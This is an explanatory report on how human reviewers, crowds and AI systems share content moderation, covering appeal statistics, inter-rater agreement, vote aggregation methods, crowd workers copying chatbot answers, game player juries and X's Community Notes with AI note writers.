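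Enforcement relies on people much more for some rules than for others. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union in the first half of 2025, allows a rough comparison. The percentages below are calculated from its counts of removals, complaints and restored posts.

| Rule | Removals not automated | Complaints that led to restoration | Restored posts as a share of removals |
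|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 89% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 85% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 51% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 6% | 55% | 7.6% |

The number of restored posts doesn't show whether people make fewer mistakes than software. People and software were enforcing different rules, and a second reviewer may find it easier to recognise an innocent photograph than to clear an ambiguous threat. The number also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

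*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta staff (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), argues that successful appeals can still show the minimum share of removals that were wrong. If a company removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard, provided the reversals were sound. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing how many other users could have appealed, but the company must match each reversal to the group of removals it came from. Meta's Facebook counts can include restorations that follow complaints from an earlier period, so the last column of the table gives an approximate minimum.

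"Wrong" here means contrary to the company's rules. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the people who audit decisions share a rulebook and training with the system they measure, so they can repeat its mistakes. Changes in training can also alter the measured amount of harm. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

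Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that people in the EU can also take a dispute to reviewers outside the company. Courthouse News reported that the centre had examined more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. Users chose which refusals to challenge, so the figure can't be generalised to all refusals, but it shows how often a second group of reviewers can reach the opposite decision on contested posts.

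Meta's breakdown by language covers only automated removals. The share later restored ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. For people, the closest comparison by language comes from studies of how often they agree with each other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people can agree often by luck. If each approves nine posts in ten at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Chen and colleagues used for their three coders, extends the idea to larger groups.

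In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) asked 863 registered users whether each of ten uncivil comments should stay up. The comments came from the comment sections of AOL, an American news portal, and a professional moderator had already made a decision on each one. The paper gives the counts needed for a full calculation.

| | Moderator publishes | Moderator blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
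| User publishes | 3,027 | 2,651 | 5,678 |
| User blocks | 1,273 | 1,637 | 2,910 |
| Total | 4,300 | 4,288 | 8,588 |

Users and moderators agreed in 4,664 cases (3,027 + 1,637), or 54.3%. Users published 66.1% of the time and moderators 50.1%. If their choices were unrelated, both would publish in 0.661 × 0.501 = 33.1% of cases and both would block in 0.339 × 0.499 = 16.9%, giving 50.0% agreement by chance. Kappa is (0.543 − 0.500) ÷ (1 − 0.500), or about 0.09. There were only ten comments, with one professional decision on each, so a different selection could give a quite different result.

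Kappa can be low even when people agree on almost everything. Suppose two reviewers each label 20 of 1,000 posts as scams, but only five posts get the label from both. They agree on 97% of the posts, although they would agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of posts both for scams and for adult content, but average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rare and harder to label consistently.

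On the study's main question, about hate speech, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.50 overall. When they separated violent from non-violent hate, kappa averaged 0.67 across languages but ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. The annotators were not platform staff, who train longer on one company's rules and might agree more.

Reviewers may also agree less on the cases they receive than on a random sample, because deferral selects the difficult ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people judged posts on which two AI models had disagreed about the rules of Bluesky, a social network. Their kappa was 0.27. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable. An organisation should measure agreement on its own review queue before relying on a figure from ordinary posts.

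### Disagreement without a single right answer

A low kappa can mean that reviewers are making mistakes or that they are applying different standards. One way to find out which is to show the same person the same case twice, as *From Days to Minutes* did in its regrading test. Changed answers suggest inconsistency rather than different standards.

Reviewers can also agree more when they are asked to apply written rules instead of giving their own opinions. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had annotators judge Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules. The rules seem to have settled some differences of opinion, but much disagreement remained, either because people misapplied the rules or because the rules allowed more than one reading.

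In Barnoy's study, users who wanted a comment to stay up said in 38% of cases that it was not toxic. In another 35%, they accepted that it was uncivil but thought removal went too far. Someone in the second group may agree with the moderator about how uncivil a comment is and still have a different threshold for removing it. The survey asked users what they thought the site should do, while the moderators were enforcing its policy, so it would be unfair to count the users' answers as errors.

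Communities can also differ over what a remark or gesture means. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) gives the example of a gesture that signals approval in one country but is offensive in Brazil. In a study of posts about Tigray, in Ethiopia, annotators often disagreed with a rulebook based on the policy of the social network X. Some felt the rulebook left out new words that people were using to dehumanise certain groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*.

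A majority label hides disagreements like these. If one annotator recognises a new slur and two do not, the recorded answer is "harmless", and the label alone doesn't show that the best-informed annotator disagreed. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to treat the majority's reading as correct. Tech Policy Press warns that majority voting can entrench existing hierarchies.

The argument for consistency is that a post must either stay up or come down, and users deserve the same treatment whichever reviewer they get. *CoPE* (2025) describes how companies try to make decisions predictable by writing rules that leave as little as possible to frontline moderators' personal judgement. Such rules often tell moderators when to pass a difficult case to someone who can consider it more carefully. But if a rule is based on a misunderstanding of a community's language, moderators who follow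 it will repeat the mistake every time.

When reviewers disagree, a service can act on one answer and still store each reviewer's label and reason. It could then send two-to-one splits to someone who knows the language or community, and check whether one group of reviewers keeps being outvoted. If the splits mostly involve one rule, rewriting it will probably help more than retraining the reviewers.

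## Combining the answers of a crowd

A reviewer who makes many mistakes can still be useful as one of several, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong. This works only if the reviewers make their mistakes on different cases.

### Majority voting and shared errors

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton looked at a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their average was within a pound of the actual weight, according to *How the Wisdom of Crowds Could Fight Facebook's Fact-Checking Problem* (Allen and Rand, 2021). Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

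For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when voting helps, a result known as his jury theorem. Suppose that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority is then right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of eleven 92%. If each juror is right less than half the time, a majority is right less often than a single juror. At 40% each, a jury of three is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on cases that most readers misjudge, such as a threat in slang that few of them know.

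In the message-scanning example, a single reader per flag confirmed 810 of the 900 flagged threats and about 500 harmless messages. Suppose three people read each flagged message independently and the service follows the majority. Each reader confirms a threat with probability 0.9, so at least two of the three do so with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. Each reader wrongly confirms a harmless message with probability 0.05, so at least two do so with probability 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.00725. The majority therefore confirms about 875 threats and 72 harmless messages, so about 92% of its confirmations are right.

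Having three people read each message takes 32,670 readings instead of 10,890. The service could get the same result with about 22,900 readings by calling in the third reader only when the first two disagree. Each extra reader also exposes private messages to another stranger.

Real readers tend to misjudge the same messages. A violent song lyric, for example, can look like a threat to anyone who doesn't know the song. Suppose that every reader mistakes the same 3% of 10,000 harmless messages for threats, and that each reader is wrong on about 2% of the rest, which keeps the overall error rate at about 5%. A majority of three readers then wrongly confirms all 300 of the misleading messages as threats, along with about 12 others.

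| | Threats confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 810 | about 500 | 62% |
| Three readers, independent errors | about 875 | about 72 | 92% |
| Three readers, some shared errors | about 875 | about 312 | 74% |
| Five readers, independent errors | about 892 | about 12 | 99% |
| Five readers, some shared errors | about 892 | about 301 | 75% |

Going from three readers to five removes nearly all of the 12 but none of the 300. Each reader is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. The table also assumes that readers miss threats independently. If some threats looked harmless to everyone, the 875 would fall too.

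A panel with equal votes can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions about law. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 57.7%. Suppose a panel of three readers has a similar spread, with one right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the service would do better to follow the best reader alone.

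### The Dawid–Skene method

A service can give more weight to accurate workers if it knows who they are, but testing them takes cases with known answers. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate workers' error rates from their answers alone. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, uses it to estimate each worker's error rates, then uses those rates to work out the most likely answers, and repeats the last two steps. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) outlines the procedure.

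Take five workers and six messages. Workers D and E answer "harmless" every time, perhaps without reading.

| Messages | Who answers "threat" | Starting guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C | 60% | 94% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | A, B | 40% | 52% | 84% | 99% |

A majority vote dismisses message 6 by three to two. Dawid–Skene reaches the opposite answer in these steps:

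1. The starting guess for each message is the share of workers who called it a threat. Messages 1 and 2 each count as 0.6 of a threat and message 6 as 0.4, which makes 1.6 threats and 4.4 harmless messages in all.
2. The method then estimates each worker's error rates. A and B confirmed all 1.6 threats, C confirmed 1.2 of them (75%), and D and E confirmed none. A and B also confirmed 1.4 of the 4.4 harmless messages (32%), and C confirmed 0.8 (18%).
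3. These rates give a new probability for each message. Threats make up 27% of the total. If message 6 is a threat, A and B were certain to confirm it and C had a 25% chance of dismissing it, which gives 0.27 × 1 × 1 × 0.25, or 0.067. If it is harmless, the figure is 0.73 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.82, or 0.061. D and E would have dismissed it either way, so their answers make no difference. The probability of a threat is 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.061), or 52%.
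4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Six messages are too few to support a figure of 99%, and a real service would need many answers from each worker. The method also assumes that the workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It gave A and B their weight because they agreed with each other, and it would have done the same if they had copied their answers from one source.

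It also assumes a single right answer, so it tends to give less weight to a worker who is regularly outvoted because they understand a community's slang.

### Test questions and pay

Seeded cases let a service check workers without relying on other workers' answers. Someone who guesses on ten two-choice questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. The test needs plenty of real threats, though. If it had the same mix as the flagged messages, a worker who always answered "harmless" would get about nine in ten right.

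Bonuses for agreement have a similar weakness. Paying per message rewards speed, so a service might add a bonus for agreeing with another reader. In the example, two honest readers would agree on 90% of flagged messages, but someone who always answered "harmless" without reading them would agree with an honest reader on 88% and earn almost the same bonus.

Zhang and colleagues describe a better score, *correlated agreement*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the rate at which two workers agree on the same message, minus the rate at which one worker's answer to a message matches the other's answer to a different message. The worker who always answers "harmless" agrees with an honest reader 88% of the time in both comparisons, and so scores zero. Two honest readers score about 11 percentage points, because they agree more often when they have read the same message.

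### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Researchers have used crowds to label text on a large scale since 2008, when a study by Snow and colleagues showed that the combined labels of non-experts could match expert quality on language tasks (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). Judging whether news is true is harder, because the answer may not be in the text.

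In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared the judgements of lay readers and professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for fact-checking. The professionals evaluated the whole article, while the lay readers saw only the headline and opening sentence. Small, politically balanced groups of lay readers still agreed closely with the professionals. MIT News reported an estimated cost of about $0.90 per story.

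The political balance of a crowd may matter as much as the number of readers in it. People on one side can be too quick to believe stories that flatter their side, and adding more of them would repeat the error. When both sides vote, some of these errors point in opposite directions and cancel out.

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had ordinary people judge news in real time and found that the crowd was less effective than professional fact-checkers at identifying false and misleading stories. One possible reason is that readers of a new story all lack the same facts, because nobody has yet published a correction. They would then share the same error, and extra votes could not fix it, whereas professionals can phone a source or look for the original document.

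A later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), favours crowds, although three of its four authors also worked on the 2021 study of 207 articles. The two experiments are compatible if crowds are good at recognising implausible stories and poor at checking plausible new ones. Services that need a verdict within hours and volunteer schemes such as X's Community Notes should give more weight to the result of Godel and colleagues.

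### Player juries

Online games have run some of the largest crowd reviews. Riot Games, which makes the team game League of Legends, was receiving tens of thousands of complaints a day about players' behaviour. In 2011 it opened the Tribunal, where experienced players read reported cases and voted to punish or pardon. PC Gamer's *Riot Games hopes tribunal system will clean up League of Legends community* reported that, to stop jurors using programs to collect rewards, Riot would make them spend at least 60 seconds on a case and type in a code. Riot's staff would decide the most serious cases.

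Players cast about 16 million votes in the first months of the League of Legends Tribunal and punished 1.4% of all players, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players*. Half of those punished later improved their behaviour. The 1.4% is a share of all players, so it doesn't show how often accused players were punished.

Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014. Its designer, Jeffrey Lin, later explained that the system was slow and worked only in English, and that jurors leaned towards guilty verdicts because they saw only bad behaviour (Kotaku Australia, 2015). He said a new version was coming. Dot Esports adds in its account of the closure that, for a time, players could earn in-game currency when a case ended in punishment. Such an incentive pushes every juror towards a guilty verdict, so a bigger jury would not have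 corrected the bias.

In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game made by Valve, players watched replays and judged suspected cheaters through a system called Overwatch. They convicted in only 15–30% of the cases reported by other players. Valve then trained a program, VACnet, to detect suspicious aiming in sequences of 140 shots and send those cases to the reviewers, who convicted in 80–95% of them (PC Gamer, *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*).

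The higher conviction rate does not prove that the verdicts were right. VACnet learned from Overwatch verdicts to predict whether a juror would convict. If jurors mistook brilliant players for cheaters, VACnet would learn to send them more brilliant players, and the conviction rate would stay high. A fall in cheating would be better evidence, and McDonald (2018), a Valve programmer, claimed that some kinds of cheating had fallen by a factor of one hundred.

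In 2018 Valve was keeping Overwatch partly because it needed new human verdicts to train VACnet to detect new cheats. But a teenager trained a program on earlier successful reports and let it review Overwatch cases for two years. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* reports that 14,515 of the program's 14,782 cases ended in a ban. A program trained on other reviewers' verdicts adds little independent evidence, however often it agrees with them.

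### Workers who ask a chatbot

Paid crowd workers can now do something similar without building anything. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33–46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures probably overstate how often workers use one for other tasks.

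More recent measurements of AI use differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

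The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 tasks those users had submitted on Prolific. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. About 68% of them had done so at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The data did not cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, so the true share may be higher.

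Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covered a 2026 study which found that they produced fewer than 1% of responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector it used, which outsiders cannot test.

About half of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short answers, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers. A threat review requires only a click, though, which a worker may find quicker than consulting a chatbot.

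### Why copied answers defeat the vote

If two readers on a panel of three paste a message into the same chatbot and both report its answer, that answer wins whatever the third reader thinks. If the chatbot is as accurate as one reader in the message-scanning example, the panel confirms 810 threats and about 500 harmless messages, the same as one reader would, even though the service has paid for three. The votes also agree more often, so the service loses the disagreement that would have helped it identify difficult cases.

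The risk depends on where the workers come from. If 1% of answers are copied and the service assigns readers at random, at least two of the three answers will be copied on about 0.03% of messages. If 8% of answers are copied, this rises to about 2% of messages, and if 84% are copied, to about 93%. The 8% and 84% rates come from people flagged for AI use on open-ended questions, and Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these people had also used AI on the multiple-choice questions.

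Using different chatbots only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the relevant measure is how often both models fail on the same message. The 60% figure does not measure that, but it is a reason to doubt that such failures are independent.

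The readers' chatbots may also repeat the classifier's mistakes. All 9,990 harmless messages are in the queue because the classifier misjudged them, and a chatbot will misjudge some of them for the same reason. A worker who uses the chatbot only as a second opinion can still be swayed by its answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), one label became nearly five times as common when annotators could see a language model's suggestions.

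Dawid–Skene can make this worse. In the six-message example, suppose A and B had both copied a chatbot that was wrong about message 6. A majority vote would have chosen the other three workers' correct answer, but Dawid–Skene would have overruled them. Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers in real labelling data with simulated cheats, including ones who copied GPT-4, and tested how well each method distinguished the cheats from the genuine workers. On one dataset, Dawid–Skene rated a random genuine worker above a random cheat only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

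The paper's own method scored 85%. The service asks a chatbot the same questions, then compares workers only across questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Within such a group, workers who copied the chatbot agree about as often on different messages as on the same one, while those who read the messages agree more often on the same one. The method works best when the service and the cheating workers use the same model, and it may fail against someone who reads each message and then mixes in the chatbot's answer.

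Simpler controls have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a language model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. The survey's comprehension question was a more effective check than expected. Leading chatbots could answer it, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else, perhaps because the suspected users clicked through the multiple-choice questions without asking the chatbot.

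The risk of losing pay does little at present to deter workers from using AI. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Because a few people did most of the copying, the team recommends tracking workers across many tasks. Without the 21 heaviest users, 0.4% of submissions would have been AI-assisted instead of 1%, but a service would have to identify such people before assigning them any cases.

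## Volunteer review at scale on Community Notes

AI systems openly write notes for Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme of the social network X, but only people decide which of those notes appear.

A note is a short correction or explanation that someone proposes for a post they consider misleading. Volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows it under the post if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The company, then called Twitter, began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. It publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so the programme is the best-documented crowd review of its size.

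*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) counts 1,408,000 people who had written or rated a note by June 2026. In a typical month, about 40,000 people write a note, and about 605,000 write or rate one. Newcomers can rate notes but can't write them until their ratings have matched the final verdict on enough notes. This rule rewards them for predicting the crowd as well as for judging the note.

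### How X scores a note

In the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who gave them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that volunteers favoured notes by people on their own political side. X replaced this method with a *bridging algorithm*, which selects notes that appeal to people with opposing views.

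Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm models the rating that person u gives to note n as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- μ is the baseline, the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater effect, which is high for someone who rates generously.
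- iₙ is the note effect, the part of the rating that the algorithm credits to the note itself.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the viewpoint term. It raises the expected rating when the person and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

Volunteers do not state their politics, so the algorithm infers their viewpoints from their ratings. *Community Notes by X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the table of ratings is mostly blank because each person rates only a small fraction of the notes. The algorithm adjusts all the numbers in its formula together to fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with opposite viewpoint scores. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its note effect is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5.

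Suppose the baseline is 0.3, no rater is unusually generous, and the raters fall into two camps with viewpoint scores of +1 and −1. Two notes each receive ten ratings, eight "helpful" and two "not helpful".

| | "Helpful" from the +1 camp | "Helpful" from the −1 camp | Note effect | Note's viewpoint score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Not shown |

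Both camps give note A an average of 0.8, so viewpoint has no effect and the note effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Note B gets an average of 1 from one camp and 0 from the other. The formula fits those averages with a note effect of only 0.2, because viewpoint adds 0.5 in one camp and subtracts 0.5 in the other (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0). A majority vote would have shown both notes. If note A's ten raters were all generous, with a rater effect of 0.2 each, its note effect would drop to 0.3 and X would not show it. The real algorithm also penalises notes with few ratings, so its figures would differ somewhat.

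Dawid–Skene gives people more weight when they agree with each other, whereas the bridging algorithm discounts agreement among people who usually agree. This discount protects against mistakes shared by one political side, but not those shared by both. The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so evidence of accuracy has to come from elsewhere. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate, though the study covered only one subject. Truong and colleagues found, in simulations, that biased or coordinated rating can distort which notes appear.

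### Posts that never get a note

In the four years to January 2025, volunteers proposed 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of those posts ever got a note rated helpful. Of the notes, 8.3% ended up rated helpful and 87.7% stayed at "needs more ratings". These figures leave out misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note.

More ratings would not be enough to get every undecided note displayed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026, and ten is the practical minimum for display. The other 46% had at least ten but lacked the agreement X requires. The post with the most proposed notes in the four-year data, Donald Trump's mugshot of August 2023, had 90, none of which reached helpful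 status.

So the algorithm misses some good notes in guarding against one-sided ones. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. When one side rejects a note, the ratings look much the same whether the note is slanted or true but unwelcome.

The share of notes rated helpful has also fallen, from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Truong and colleagues. Using data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the share at about 10% and describe a broad decline since May 2024. The decline could come from worse notes, more divisive subjects or too many notes for the available raters, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

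Writers are also leaving sooner. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether the low display rate could be the reason by comparing newcomers whose first notes had scored just above and just below the 0.4 threshold. Having a first note displayed raised the chance of writing another by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so there may be no effect.

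### How long a note takes

Published figures for the delay range from about six hours to more than a day. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a paper from the think tank R Street Institute, gives the shortest. The figures differ mostly because they measure the delay in different ways.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 hours | Median time from writing a note to its first verdict, helpful or not, September 2025 to March 2026 | R Street Institute |
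| 21 to 22 hours | Mean time for the same notes | R Street Institute |
| 15 hours | Mean time until a note appears, in an earlier study | Cited by Mohammadi and colleagues |
| 26 hours | Mean time from writing a note to helpful status, January 2021 to January 2025 | Mohammadi and colleagues |

Three-quarters of the notes in the R Street data got their verdict within about 15 hours, but one in ten took nearly two days or longer, and these slow cases pull the mean far above the median. Most notes never get a verdict, and all of the averages leave them out. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes* that X normally locks a note's status after 14 days, but this deadline doesn't measure how long verdicts take.

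Figures that count from when a note is written understate how long readers wait, because somebody has to write the note first. X offers AI writers several lists of posts that users have questioned. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old when it reached the list with the strongest demand, and about three hours old when it reached the largest list. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which 99.3% of misleading posts drew a debunking reply within two hours, while a note took 24 hours on average to appear, so most of the delay comes after somebody has spotted the error.

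The delay reduces the benefit. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But the study that reported the 15-hour average found that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by X staff and academics, proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division of labour, and outside developers can run their own AI writers. Each new AI writer submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and expressions of opinion.

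After that, volunteers' verdicts determine how much an AI writer may publish. X subtracts the number of the writer's notes rated "not helpful" from the number rated helpful, then divides by the writer's total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer that produces many bad notes therefore soon loses most of its access to the raters. Few review queues limit a machine's submissions this way.

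Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company that runs it. They report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The figure combines human and AI notes, and they had no comparison group without AI. Part of the rise may also be recovery from an earlier decline, since Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues note that people now write far fewer notes that get displayed than they once did.

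In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while its notes received 22% of ratings. Per rating received, it produced nearly four times as many displayed notes as all other writers combined. One reason is that software checks its notes every minute and withdraws those likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also means that a program sometimes rejects a note by predicting the volunteers' verdict before they have reached one.

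Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some of those volunteers would presumably have written a note if the AI had not, so fewer than 42% of the posts would have gone uncorrected without it. Conversely, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by AI.

The company trained this AI writer on notes that people had found helpful. Its success shows that it is good at predicting what raters will find helpful, much as VACnet learned to predict the verdicts of Counter-Strike jurors. Only an outside check could show how often its notes are true.

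R Street Institute, which uses the same paper to argue against European-style regulation of online content, counted how many volunteer ratings it took to get one note displayed. It took 304 for AI notes and 908 for human notes. AI notes needed fewer because each drew fewer ratings, about 55 against 81, and because X displayed a larger share of them, 18.0% against 8.9%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. AI writers can propose notes only on posts they classify as misleading, but 17.6% of human notes said the post was not misleading, often to argue that it needed no note, and X does not display notes that argue this. If the 17.6% drew an average number of ratings and none reached helpful status, excluding them would lower the human figure to about 750, still more than twice the AI figure.

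A field test of one AI writer had the opposite result. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that 13.07% of its notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. They also found that 1.12% of its notes were judged unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human notes. The 18.02% figure is double the human rate in the R Street data, so the two studies evidently compared AI with different sets of human notes. The AI writer also posted later, so its notes received fewer ratings and were less likely to be displayed. The choice of posts and the timing of notes may affect these rates as much as the quality of the writing.

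Volunteers can tell when an accurate note isn't needed. Of the ratings that marked an AI note unhelpful, 50.6% gave the reason "note not needed", compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, the AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Volunteers caught the mistake, which the courts had first made with Paul Chambers. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on such complaints over seven months, assuming 90 seconds per rating.

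### Too few raters

In February 2026 X tried a closer partnership called Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the system revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined the first three months. Revision improved the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful overall, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

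The most likely explanation is a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. In practice, a note needs at least ten to be displayed. Only 41% of the people who rated a first draft came back for the second. The three kinds of note are not directly comparable, because 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note and may have been harder or less visible. Still, asking volunteers to edit as well as rate does not seem to have brought in more of them.

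R Street suggests adding AI raters, with less weight than people, to relieve the shortage. That would weaken the main safeguard, because an AI rater that misses the same jokes as the AI writer would approve the writer's unnecessary corrections.

### Languages and professional fact-checkers

The shortage is worst outside a few languages. Stewart and colleagues sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. 62% were in English, and over 90% were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or French. India is among the countries that post most on X, but fewer than 700 notes were in Indian languages.

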